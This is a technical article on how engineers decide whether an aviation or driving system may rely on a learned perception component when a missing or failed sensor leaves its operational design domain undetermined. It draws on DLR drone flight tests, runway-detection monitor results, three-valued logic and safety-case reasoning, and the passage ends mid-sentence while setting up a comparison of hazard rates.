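# Using a learned component when a missing or failed sensor leaves its operating domain undetermined

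## Learned components and the conditions they are designed for

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. Engineers can vouch for it only under stated operating conditions, which they call its operational design domain (ODD). Checking that those conditions hold while the system runs requires sensors, such as one for height, another for position, and the camera itself for haze or darkness. If a sensor is missing or fails, the remaining data may not show whether the component is still within its ODD. People in aviation and automated driving are giving learned components work on which lives depend, so they have to decide how a component may be used when this happens.

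### Why test results have limits

In conventional software, a programmer writes rules to implement a specification, and a reviewer can trace the code back to its requirements. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues explain in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that in machine learning, statistical algorithms infer the intended behaviour from data. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs agree well enough with labelled examples. Nothing in the finished network corresponds to a written rule for what a person looks like from above, so a reviewer must rely on tests.

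Tests, however, measure performance only on a sample of conditions. If a detector finds 95 of every 100 people in photographs from midday flights over bare concrete, its engineers may expect a similar rate in new photographs like these, but they have learned almost nothing about how it performs at dusk or over long grass. The network will still return an answer in those conditions, with no outward sign that the 95% rate no longer applies. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) make the same point about places, noting that pictures of people on grass and fields are poor preparation for detecting people in a city.

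A developer has to state the conditions a learned component is designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD), and then show that the data cover them. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), current European aviation guidelines require proof that no critical gaps exist within the ODD. This is hard to prove because even four parameters with ten bands each make 10,000 combinations.

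### The system's domain and the component's domain

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of a whole AI-based system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component inside it. The operational domain covers the conditions in which the system should function as intended, in line with its planned use. The ODD lists operating parameters, with a range for each and a distribution that gives how often each value should occur. It also records where the permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another. For instance, a camera-based detector might work at high speed only in bright light.

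Aviation engineers have long written down an aircraft's operating conditions, but not in enough detail to choose training data. EASA therefore adds a more detailed list, the ODD, which guides what data developers collect and sets what the system should monitor in operation.

Kaakai and colleagues use a hypothetical aircraft to show how the two domains can differ. The aircraft's operational domain is its flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and airspeed. The designers assign the take-off portion of this envelope to a learned component, from 1,300 feet below sea level up to 15,000 feet and at speeds up to Mach 0.4. They then find that they have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The aircraft's operational domain still allows it to take off from an airport below sea level, but the model would then be outside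 its own domain and its output would have no basis.

The same authors sort ODD parameters into three groups: the environment, the operation of the aircraft, and the health of the system. The health group lets a designer include a sensor failure in the ODD as a condition the component must tolerate. If the designer specified and tested the component for operation without a given sensor, losing that sensor need not take the component outside its ODD.

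Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that the automotive industry uses "ODD" for the conditions of the whole driving system, which is roughly what EASA calls the operational domain. Readers of both literatures therefore have to check whether "ODD" means the conditions for the whole vehicle or for a network inside it.

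EASA's concept paper is guidance, not regulation, and EASA has since released a proposed third issue for comment. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, which EASA describes as detailed specifications responding to the EU's AI Act.

### Monitoring, fallback and the safety case

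A *domain monitor* is the function that checks during operation whether the conditions of the ODD hold. In the simplest case it compares a measurement with a limit. Its result can be no more reliable than the measurement, and it covers only the parameters that someone has listed.

*Out-of-distribution detection* tests whether an input resembles the component's training data. It can disagree with the domain monitor. For example, a photograph through a dirty lens may be taken at a permitted height and speed but look unlike anything in the training set. EASA's guidance calls for both checks.

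A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Werner and colleagues use the closely related term "assurance case", and treat a defined ODD as a prerequisite for building one under EASA's scheme. The ODD sets the conditions under which the argument's claims apply. For example, the argument may claim that a detector finds people reliably when the aircraft is within a given height range, below a given speed and over a given type of ground. Test results support the claim about reliability, but only the domain monitor can show whether those conditions hold at a given moment.

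A *fallback* is whatever takes over when the component should no longer be relied on. It can be a person, a simpler function or a manoeuvre. In aviation, an architecture called run-time assurance makes the handover automatic. Automated driving adds the *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot continue its trip, typically at rest on the hard shoulder. Aircraft have no close equivalent in mid-air, although a drone can come near to one by hovering while its battery lasts.

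### A person detector for air-taxi landings

An experiment by Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) illustrates these terms. They consider an air taxi approaching a vertiport, a small landing site in a city. A learned component processes images from a downward-facing camera and marks any people on the ground. If it detects someone, the aircraft must break off the landing and, for example, use another vertiport.

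If the detector misses a person, the aircraft lands on an occupied site. A false alarm is much less serious as long as the aircraft can hover, divert or call on a pilot, because it only prevents the landing.

For the trials, the team mounted the detector on a six-rotor drone. The detector is a compact version of YOLOv7, a widely used family of object detectors, and processes up to 15 images a second on board. The team trained it on a public database of aerial images and pictures from its own earlier flights. The team then set limits for the aircraft and narrower limits for the detector.

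| Parameter | Operational domain of the aircraft | ODD of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four partly overlapping geofences on the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit |

Each limit controls something that affects the camera image. Height determines how many pixels a person occupies, and speed can blur the picture. The camera is fixed to the drone, so it tilts whenever the drone accelerates or brakes, which changes the outline of a person in the image. The geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, keeps the background to a plain stretch of airfield, without the trees, streets and cars that would make detection harder. The numbers came from the available training data and engineering judgement, so they do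 not mark measured points at which the detector starts to fail. A landing aircraft has to pass below 20 m, where the detector is outside its ODD, so the detector can be relied on to confirm that the vertiport is empty only before the last part of the descent.

The domain monitor takes its data from a flight controller in the payload. It compares speed and camera angle directly with their limits. Satellite positioning gives altitude relative to a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor finds height above the ground by subtracting the terrain elevation, which it looks up in a stored map. The geofence check also uses the satellite position, so two of the four checks depend on it.

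A separate out-of-distribution monitor computes four properties of every image and scales each to a value between 0 and 1:

- *Brightness* is the mean grey value of all pixels.
- *Saturation* is the mean strength of colour, which can drop in hazy weather.
- *Entropy* stands in for contrast. With *p*(*i*) as the share of pixels that have grey value *i*, it is *H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), divided by its maximum of 8 for 256 grey values.
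- *Edges* is the share of pixels above a fixed threshold after a filter has picked out abrupt changes between neighbours.

Fixed limits on these values remove very dark or badly blurred pictures. The team also compares each new image with the training images, which requires combining the four values. One option is to reject an image if any single value is unusual. The other is to use the Mahalanobis distance, *d*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)), where *x* holds the image's values, μ their averages over the training images and Σ their covariances. This distance accounts for how the properties vary together, so a combination can count as unusual even if each value alone looks ordinary. Someone must still choose the cut-off. A strict one should improve the detector's results on the remaining images, but it also leaves the aircraft without a detector more often.

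Both monitors feed a safety switch, which treats the detector's output as trustworthy only when the domain monitor indicates no violation and the image is classified as in distribution. A ground operator receives the video overlaid with the detections and monitoring results. In the intended design, a warning light shows when the monitor is rejecting images, a counter shows how many were rejected in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot, who always sees the video, serves as the fallback.

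### What the flights showed

In October 2022 the team flew the drone twelve times at Cochstedt over two mock vertiports and a cluster of containers, using the containers to represent buildings and mannequins to represent people. They kept the route the same but varied the height, speed, camera angle and position of the mannequins. On six flights they deliberately broke at least one ODD limit, including one flight at 80 m and two with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team selected 587 of these at random and labelled them by hand, marking 684 objects for the detector to find.

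The team scored the detector by precision and recall. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP counts true positives and FP counts false positives. Recall is the share of actual targets it finds, TP / (TP + FN), where FN counts missed targets. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

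Over all 587 images, precision was 0.74 and recall 0.51, so the detector missed about half of its targets. When the team counted only images inside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87, which is good evidence that the detector works better within those limits. The size of the gain is less informative, because the team had deliberately flown far outside the limits, and a test set with fewer pictures from 80 m would have shown a smaller gain. Even inside the ODD, the detector still missed roughly one target in eight in a single image. Torens and colleagues observe that a hovering aircraft can examine the site many times over a few seconds. This helps if the misses vary from one image to the next, but much less if a particular figure on a particular surface is hard to detect every time.

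For the twelfth flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so height, speed and angle were all within the ODD. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely differed from those of the other flights. Only the edge measure revealed the fault, never exceeding 0.01 with the tape on or falling below 0.1 without it. The taped images fit EASA's definition of a *novelty*, which is data that lie inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if it included one more parameter, in this case sharpness. The team made this comparison afterwards on recorded images, and only for one fairly severe kind of blur. A thin film of dirt might well produce values between 0.01 and 0.1.

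The test setting was also limited. The mannequins did not walk, crouch or carry umbrellas, and one concrete airfield in good daylight differs greatly from a city roof in November. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes later DLR work that simulates rain, snow and fog, which should widen the range of conditions. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested whether filtering improves the detector's results, but not whether an aircraft could act on a warning in time.

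None of the twelve flights tested the domain monitor with its own data missing. The team had reason to consider such a failure, because the flight controller that supplied the monitor's measurements ran a non-stable version of its software. They steered the drone with another controller in case the first failed in mid-air, which protected the aircraft but gave the monitor no spare source of data. Without a height reading, the monitor has nothing to compare with 20 m and 50 m, and the domain is undetermined, meaning the available data show neither that the detector is inside its ODD nor that it is outside. If the height reading stops during an approach while the camera still delivers sharp, ordinary pictures in which the detector finds nobody, can that result still count as evidence that the vertiport is empty?

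## What becomes unknown when a sensor is lost

Whether the empty picture still counts as evidence depends on how engineers define an ODD. Torens, Schirmer and Durak, in *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, treat it as a set of constraints, each of which is either true or false in a given state of the aircraft. A state *s* satisfies the ODD *O* if and only if every constraint *c* is true in that state:

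*s* ⊨ *O* ⇔ *c*(*s*) = true for every *c* in *O*

The rule takes the state as given. The air taxi always has some height, so "between 20 and 50 m" is either true or false at every moment. But the domain monitor relies only on readings, and when the height reading stops, it cannot determine which. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines ODD monitoring for road vehicles as checking the conditions measured by the vehicle's sensors against the ODD specification, and that check also has only two possible results, true or false.

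### A third value

Researchers in run-time verification, which checks systems while they run, have long dealt with incomplete observation. According to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), a monitor typically observes only part of what a system does, so its verdict may be inconclusive. The logic in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) therefore has three truth values and defines "not" and "or" for all three.

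An ODD joins its constraints with "and", so with the values ranked false < unknown < true, the whole ODD takes the lowest value among its constraints. The component is inside the ODD only if every constraint is true, and one false constraint puts it outside, whatever the others are. If one constraint is unknown and the rest are true, the whole ODD is unknown, because the missing value could make the ODD true or false.

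On the DLR drone, the height and geofence checks both rely on satellite position, so losing it makes both constraints unknown. The table shows an example in which the drone is actually at 35 m and inside its geofence.

| Constraint | All readings present, 5 m/s | Satellite position lost, 5 m/s | Satellite position lost, 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height 20 to 50 m | True | Unknown | Unknown |
| Inside the geofence | True | Unknown | Unknown |
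| Speed 0 to 10 m/s | True | True | False |
| Camera angle −10° to +10° | True | True | True |
| ODD as a whole | True (inside) | Unknown (undetermined) | False (outside) |

At 12 m/s the detector is outside its ODD whatever the missing values are, so the satellite failure does not change the verdict. At 5 m/s the verdict depends on the two missing values. If the flight controller also uses satellite signals to estimate speed, as many do, it may also become unknown whether the speed constraint is met. Torens and colleagues describe the set-up in their flight tests as redundant because the monitor uses sensors other than the camera. Those sensors provide a check on the camera but not a second source of position.

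More exactly, let *K* be the set of all states compatible with the available readings. The component is inside its ODD if every state in *K* satisfies the ODD, and outside if none does. The domain is undetermined if only some do. When an aircraft's altimeter fails, *K* grows from covering a few metres of height to covering every height the aircraft might have.

Under this definition, even a working sensor can leave the domain undetermined. If a sensor reads 49 m with an error of up to 3 m, the true height could be anywhere from 46 to 52 m, which is a range that extends above and below the detector's upper limit. Shakeri says measurement error still needs investigation.

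The lowest-value rule gives the same "inside" results as this definition, because if every constraint is true throughout *K*, every state in *K* satisfies the ODD. But it can return "unknown" where the definition gives "outside". Suppose an aircraft loses its position on a fixed approach path that drops below 20 m in height 150 m from the site, and the ODD requires a height above 20 m and a distance under 100 m. Each constraint is unknown, but no point on the path meets both, so the component is certainly outside its ODD.

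Some unknown values don't affect whether the aircraft is inside the ODD. If an ODD requires bright light only at high speed, a light sensor can fail during slow flight without putting the combined condition in doubt. Other unknown values leave it unclear which component is usable. Torens, Schirmer and Durak propose switching between detectors, one for heights up to 20 m and another for 20 to 50 m. If the aircraft is flying at 4 m/s and its height is known only to lie between 15 and 25 m, one of the two detectors is certainly inside its ODD, but nobody can tell which.

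A missing reading can also make two monitors with the same limits give opposite results. In the DLR design, the safety switch relies on the detector only when the domain monitor indicates no violation. If every constraint is either true or false, "no violation" means that all constraints hold. When a reading is missing, a monitor may find no violation even though it can't confirm that all constraints hold. Many programming languages represent a missing number by a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. A monitor that tests for a height below 20 m or above 50 m will therefore find no violation, while one that tests for a height between 20 and 50 m will find that the constraint does not hold.

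### What the sensor was feeding

The effect of a loss also depends on where the sensor's data went. Anyone who relies on the empty picture is making three claims:

- The *performance claim* is that the detector finds people with a known reliability inside its ODD.
- The *domain claim* is that the detector is inside its ODD now.
- The *input claim* is that the detector's own sensors are working as they did in the tests.

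The drone's height data feed only the domain monitor. If they stop, the network still receives the same pixels and produces the same output. The performance claim still holds because it covers only operation inside the ODD, and the input claim still holds because the camera is unaffected. Only the domain claim loses its support. The detector may be working perfectly, but there is no longer enough evidence to apply the recall of 0.87 from the flights inside the ODD to the current image.

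A sensor that feeds only the component raises a different problem. Imagine a detector that combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one, while the monitor checks height, speed, camera angle and area. If the thermal camera fails, all four constraints are still true, but the engineers have test results only for the two cameras together. What follows depends on whether the ODD covers sensor health, as Kaakai and colleagues propose:

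- If the ODD requires both cameras, a reported failure makes that constraint false, and the component is outside its ODD, not in an undetermined domain.
- If the ODD also allows operation with one camera, all three claims survive, at the reliability the engineers measured for that configuration.
- If the ODD leaves out sensor health, the monitor keeps returning "inside" for a detector that nobody has tested in this condition.

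The drone's own camera feeds both the detector and the image monitor. If the camera goes dead, there is no output to misuse. Partial damage, such as the kind simulated with tape on the lens, is more dangerous because it alters both the detector's input and the monitor's evidence about that input.

### Four kinds of loss

If the aircraft never had the sensor, the constraint is unknown on every flight, and engineers can deal with this at the design stage. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) uses the verdict "undefined" for a requirement that no further observation could confirm or refute, and "unknown" for one that later observations may still settle.

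If a sensor fails and signals the fault, the constraint's status changes to unknown at a known moment. The system can react at once, provided its designers decided beforehand what it should do.

A stale reading is an old value that stays in the monitor's memory after updates have stopped. It looks like any other measurement, so the monitor has to check its age as well as its value. Otherwise, it may keep checking a position the aircraft has left. The set *K* grows with every second since the last update, at a rate that depends on how fast the aircraft can climb, sink or drift.

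A silently wrong sensor is the hardest case. A missing reading makes *K* larger but leaves the true state in it, whereas a silent error shifts *K* so that it no longer contains the true state. Every constraint can then come out true, and the monitor returns "inside". A third truth value gives no protection, because no constraint is unknown. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a temperature module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. A monitor that takes 30°F for 30°C will accept a temperature just below freezing as a warm day.

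Suppose the DLR drone is 60 m above the ground, but its satellite altitude is 25 m too low. The monitor calculates a height of 35 m, well within the limits. If the horizontal position is also wrong, the monitor may look up the wrong piece of terrain and place the drone inside a geofence that it has left. The monitor then finds both constraints satisfied, but their agreement is weak evidence because both depend on the same satellite data.

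Torens, Schirmer and Durak give sensors their own ODDs, which should catch some of these errors. For example, their laser altimeter is valid only up to 30 m above the ground. But the monitor needs a height from another source to check that limit, because the altimeter's own reading cannot be relied on to show that it is in range.

### Conditions that nothing on board measures

Shakeri points out that a vehicle can measure only some attributes of its surroundings. It may have no smoke detector, for instance. A requirement is *monitorable* if the running system can obtain the data needed to check it, and Cox, Coutino and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems*, set out steps for finding out whether it can. They wrote the steps for radar, but the logic carries over:

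1. Engineers ask whether the system can observe the requirement directly, as a thermometer measures temperature.
2. If it cannot, they look for a surrogate, a measurable quantity from which they can estimate the one they need. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, train monitors to do this.
3. If no surrogate exists, they work out how the system would behave if the requirement did not hold, and watch for that behaviour.
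4. If this fails too, they have to redesign the system, for example by making another measurement available.

A surrogate can be slow. Cox and colleagues cannot directly observe how often a radar produces false detections, because the targets' true positions are unknown. They instead estimate the rate from the smoothness of a target's track, since false detections scatter. On a simulated track with 1,000 detections, 8 of them false, their monitor needed about 800 detections to establish with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1.8%. At the DLR drone's 15 images a second, 800 observations would take almost a minute.

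Checking a constraint by watching for misbehaviour can return "false" or "unknown", but never "true". Cox and colleagues give the example of a radar designed for certain weather, whose false alarms rise above a threshold when the weather is different. Such a rise is evidence that the weather constraint is false. A normal rate does not show that the constraint is true, because the weather may be outside the limits without having raised the rate yet.

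Engineers may not have suitable conditions to check at run time. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) named this as one of their difficulties.

Even when nothing on board can measure a condition, there is reason to keep it in the ODD. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a system may operate at every value of an attribute that its specification does not mention, so deleting "no fog" from an ODD would amount to claiming that the component works in fog. Shakeri mentions both a vehicle that has no smoke detector and a vehicle whose sensors still function in smoke. Only in the second vehicle is there a good reason to leave smoke out of the ODD. Keeping a condition that cannot be measured has a drawback, however, because the monitor can never return "true" for it, and on a strict reading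 the component could then never be used.

It is better to keep the condition and state how somebody will establish that it holds. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, hold that a complete safety case for a driving system has to ensure that the system will not leave its ODD. Means other than on-board measurement can help ensure this. A crew can check the weather before departure, an operator can restrict flights to daylight hours, and a fence can keep pedestrians off a road. Each of these has limits. For example, fog can arrive earlier than forecast. If no such means exists, the engineers can add a sensor, move the operation to a place where the condition cannot fail, or collect more data and test the component until it no longer needs the condition.

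### Why an ordinary picture is not enough

A camera image that resembles the training images does not guarantee that the aircraft is flying in similar conditions, so the camera may not be able to replace the missing reading. Some of the literature does link resemblance to the training data with the ODD. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes estimating the expected distribution of inputs from the training set as one way to define part of the ODD. Hodge and colleagues use out-of-distribution detection to notice when a system leaves its ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates out-of-distribution monitoring from ODD monitoring, and its results can be used to calculate how often the two disagree.

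Their component finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its operational design domain requires the aircraft to be in an approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with further limits on sideways angle, roll, pitch and yaw. It also requires clear daylight without fog or rain. The dataset has no information about weather or lighting, so the domain monitor checks only the cone. The team trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images from inside the cone and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

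They compared the domain monitor with two others. The out-of-distribution monitor uses the same four image properties as the DLR team's and rejects an image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor checks values inside the network, just before its output, and rejects an image if they differ from those found with correct detections. The team counted a result as an error if the detector missed the runway or marked something else. All figures in the table are shares of the 2,212 images.

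| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Domain and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The domain monitor rejected 20.5% of the images, which is the share taken from outside the cone. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19.1%. At least one of them rejected 34.9%, so both rejected only 4.7%. The out-of-distribution monitor therefore caught about 23% of the images from outside the cone, while also rejecting about 18% of those from inside it. The chance that a test image came from outside the cone was 20.5% before the out-of-distribution check and still 19.5% for an image that passed it.

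Dario and colleagues chose a simple method, and a method that measured the runway's size and position in the image would probably do better. But no image check can determine a condition that leaves no trace in the image. In bright light, a camera with a short exposure can take equally sharp images at 8 m/s and 12 m/s, although only the lower speed is within the DLR detector's limits.

The detector was only slightly more reliable inside the cone, with errors on 19.6% of the images that the domain monitor accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images. The cone describes a normal landing, and its edges do not mark where the detector starts to fail. Together, the three monitors stopped about half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct results that Dario and colleagues consider the remaining availability too low for safety-critical use.

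In a second experiment, the team altered the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. They left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the domain monitor could not detect the damage. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with the strongest noise, which caused detector errors in 81.6% of those images. It did worse with milder damage, accepting 60% of the images with the lightest fog even though the ODD excludes all fog. Medium-strength frosted-glass blur raised the detector's error rate to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected only 19.4% of these images, almost the same share as when they were clean.

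## The argument for treating an undetermined domain as outside

When the height reading stops, the air taxi's detector may still be inside its ODD, and its picture of an empty vertiport may be correct. The cautious response is to trust the detector no more than if it were outside. The argument for this response has five premises:

1. The evidence that a learned component performs safely covers only its ODD.
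2. Safe use of the component therefore requires a claim that it is inside its ODD.
3. During operation, that claim rests on data from the domain monitor.
4. Without the data, the claim has no support.
5. A safety function may not rest on a claim that has no support.

Therefore, no safety function may rely on the component while its operating domain is undetermined, just as none may rely on it outside that domain.

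This conclusion rules out only a landing that relies on the detector having found nobody, and it leaves open what the aircraft should do instead. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), run-time monitors can detect that a system no longer meets its requirements, but they cannot determine how to respond. The aircraft may climb away, hover, or land on the judgement of a pilot who can see the site.

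Engineers also have reason to keep "unknown" and "outside" as separate verdicts in the monitor, because further evidence can change "unknown" to "inside" within seconds, while a detector outside its operational design domain stays outside until conditions change.

### Where the safety case fails

Engineers complete a safety case before an aircraft enters service, so they cannot write it around one particular approach on one particular evening. They need a general claim that whenever the landing system relies on the detector, the detector is inside its ODD:

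relies ⇒ inside

Let M be the domain monitor's verdict, and assume that the monitor never returns "true" when the detector is outside, so that M = true ⇒ inside. The designers still have to choose what the safety switch does with the verdict "unknown":

- Under a strict rule, the system relies on the detector only if M = true. Then relies ⇒ M = true ⇒ inside, and the general claim holds on every flight.
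- Under a lenient rule, the system relies on the detector unless M = false. The verdict "unknown" is then enough for reliance, and because a detector with that verdict may be outside, the general claim no longer follows.

Treating an undetermined domain as outside means building the strict rule into the switch. The rule does not help against a sensor that gives wrong readings without signaling a fault, which breaks the assumption about M.

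*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) presents safety arguments in a graphical notation that breaks each claim into smaller ones until evidence supports them directly. The table applies the same method to the air taxi, using the limits from the DLR flights, and shows the state of the argument after the aircraft loses its satellite position.

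| Claim | What supports it | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The empty picture is good enough evidence to continue the descent | The performance, input and domain claims | Unsupported |
| Performance claim: inside its ODD, the detector finds people with a known reliability | Test flights | Supported |
| Input claim: the camera is working as it did in the tests | Image monitor | Supported |
| Domain claim: the detector is inside its ODD now | The four constraints below | Unsupported |
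| Height is 20 to 50 m | Satellite altitude minus terrain elevation | Unsupported |
| Position is inside the geofence | Satellite position | Unsupported |
| Speed is at most 10 m/s | Flight controller | Supported |
| Camera angle is within 10 degrees | Flight controller | Supported |

The domain claim needs all four constraints, so it is no longer supported, and neither is the top-level claim. The performance claim is still supported, so another thousand test approaches at 35 m would not repair the argument.

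The table covers the case where the detector marks no one in the picture. If it marks a person, the system can break off the landing at any height, because acting on a detection does not rely on the claim that the detector finds nearly everyone. Designers therefore have to apply the strict rule separately to each use of an output, and they can keep using the detector for warnings after they stop using it to permit landings.

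### Doubts about the ODD itself

One can dispute the argument's premise that evidence of safe performance covers only the ODD. Engineers set many limits by judgement, and a component may still work well outside them. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, for instance, the detector made almost as many errors inside the approach cone as over all the images. If a limit hardly affects performance, losing the data needed to check it may not matter much.

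That may well be true of a particular limit, but only tests beyond the limit can show it. Once engineers have run those tests, they can widen the ODD, and the missing reading no longer leaves the domain undetermined. Until then, the component's reliability beyond the limit is a guess. An optimistic guess would have been wrong for the DLR detector, which missed a far larger share of its targets outside the limits.

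Ryan and McDermid raise a deeper objection in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* People describe an ODD in terms that make sense to them, such as road layouts, markings and weather, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid therefore distinguish the domain people write down from the one in which the network actually works. They show a picture in which YOLOv5, from the same family as the DLR team's detector, labels street art as a bus. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain must be hard for a network because it is hard for a person. In their view, tightening the written ODD and collecting more data will at best close a few more gaps, and may give engineers false confidence.

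Hodge and colleagues illustrate similar gaps with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside, but the network may not have learned it from too few training images. The network may also miss a European sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. In both European cases, a domain monitor can correctly return "inside" just before the detector makes a mistake.

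These gaps show that being inside the ODD does not guarantee a correct output. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that engineers cannot apply their test results to a situation unless it belongs to the conditions the tests represent. Recall measured across the ODD already includes the difficult cases inside it, roughly in proportion to their share of the test set. If a component can fail even under its stated conditions, uncertainty about whether those conditions hold is a further reason for caution.

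Ryan and McDermid's objection does suggest that a monitor may be measuring the wrong quantities. Dario and colleagues note that developers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, and that limits set for the whole system do not always match limits in the data. The person detector may depend less on height than on the number of pixels a person occupies. Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained network to find where it actually works and building monitors from the results, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Even if this succeeded, the system might still need the lost sensor. A picture with no one in it gives the system no person's pixels to count, so it would need the height to work out how large a person would appear.

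The premise that safe use requires a claim to be inside the ODD can also be challenged because a system may have other protection, such as a pilot who watches the video and can see the vertiport. In that case, the safety case should claim that the pilot, rather than the detector, makes the landing safe, and give evidence that a pilot can spot people in time. The detector can stay on as an aid. Hawkins and colleagues caution that people are generally poor at monitoring a system for long periods, so engineers can't assume that a pilot will notice what the detector misses.

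The premise that the domain claim rests on the monitor's data should also cover any evidence that a condition holds at that moment, not only data from one dedicated sensor. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose ODD limits the intensity of rain. The car has no instrument for measuring rainfall precisely, but a sensor controls its windscreen wipers, which switch to their rapid setting before the rain reaches the limit. The car can therefore use the rapid setting as a proxy for the edge of its domain. Such substitutes need their own justification, as the next section explains.

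### "It was inside a moment ago"

The premise that the claim has no support without the data seems too strong just after a failure. If the monitor measured a height of 35 m one second before the reading stopped, the aircraft cannot already be at 80 m. The last reading therefore remains good evidence for a short time.

Whatever stopped the sensor may also have taken the component out of its ODD. Heavy snow, for example, can cover a sensor and hide the road from the camera. This is a reason not to rely on the last reading for longer, even if it showed normal conditions and nothing else suggests that they have changed. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that loses contact with its base station when severe weather blows it out to sea. An engineer who treated the lost link as an isolated fault would miss that the drone had been blown off course.

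Bayes' rule shows how much a failure can change the estimate. Suppose that a car's learned component is designed for roads without heavy snow, and that a sensor provides the evidence about snow. All the numbers here are illustrative. Before the failure, the probability that the component is outside its ODD is 1%. In any given minute, the sensor has a 20% chance of becoming blocked if the component is outside, and a 0.1% chance if it is inside. Then

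P(outside | blocked) = (0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.67

The same calculation is easier to follow in whole numbers. In 100,000 such minutes, the component is outside its ODD for 1,000, and the sensor becomes blocked in 200 of them. It is inside for the other 99,000, and the sensor becomes blocked in 99 of those. Of the 299 blockages, 200 (about 67%) happen outside the ODD, so when the sensor becomes blocked, the component is more likely to be outside than inside.

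The result depends mainly on the ratio between the two blockage probabilities, which is 200 in this example. With the same 1% starting point, other ratios lead to very different conclusions:

| Example of what stops the sensor | How many times as likely outside as inside | Probability of being outside after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun that dazzles a camera on clear days | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| A broken connector | 1 | 1% |
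| Light spray from the road | 10 | 9% |
| Heavy snow | 200 | 67% |

A connector that breaks equally often in all weathers gives no evidence about the domain, and dazzle from the sun is mild evidence that a component designed for clear days is inside its ODD. Sensor loss therefore doesn't always make "outside" likely. The Bayesian reply shows only that engineers who want to rely on the last good reading must know how the sensor fails and how often each kind of failure occurs in different conditions. If the only message is "no signal", they have to combine all the possible causes, and one cause common in bad weather can dominate the total.

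The air taxi's satellite reception tends to be worse between tall buildings than over an airfield, so a detector geofenced to open ground is more likely to lose its position data in places where it should not be working. The loss should therefore lower confidence that the detector is inside its domain, though an engineer would need exact probabilities to calculate by how much.

### When the fallback is dangerous too

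The most important practical objection is that giving up the component may expose people to greater danger than continuing to use it. This objection concerns the final premise, which bars a safety function from relying on an unsupported claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that combine learning with physical action, gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, where stopping immediately can itself be hazardous. Handing control to a person can also be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues cite findings that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from automation.

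To compare the dangers, let q be the probability that the component is outside its ODD. Let h_in and h_out be the hazard rates when the component stays in use inside and outside the ODD, and h_f the rate in the fallback. If the component stays in use, the expected rate is

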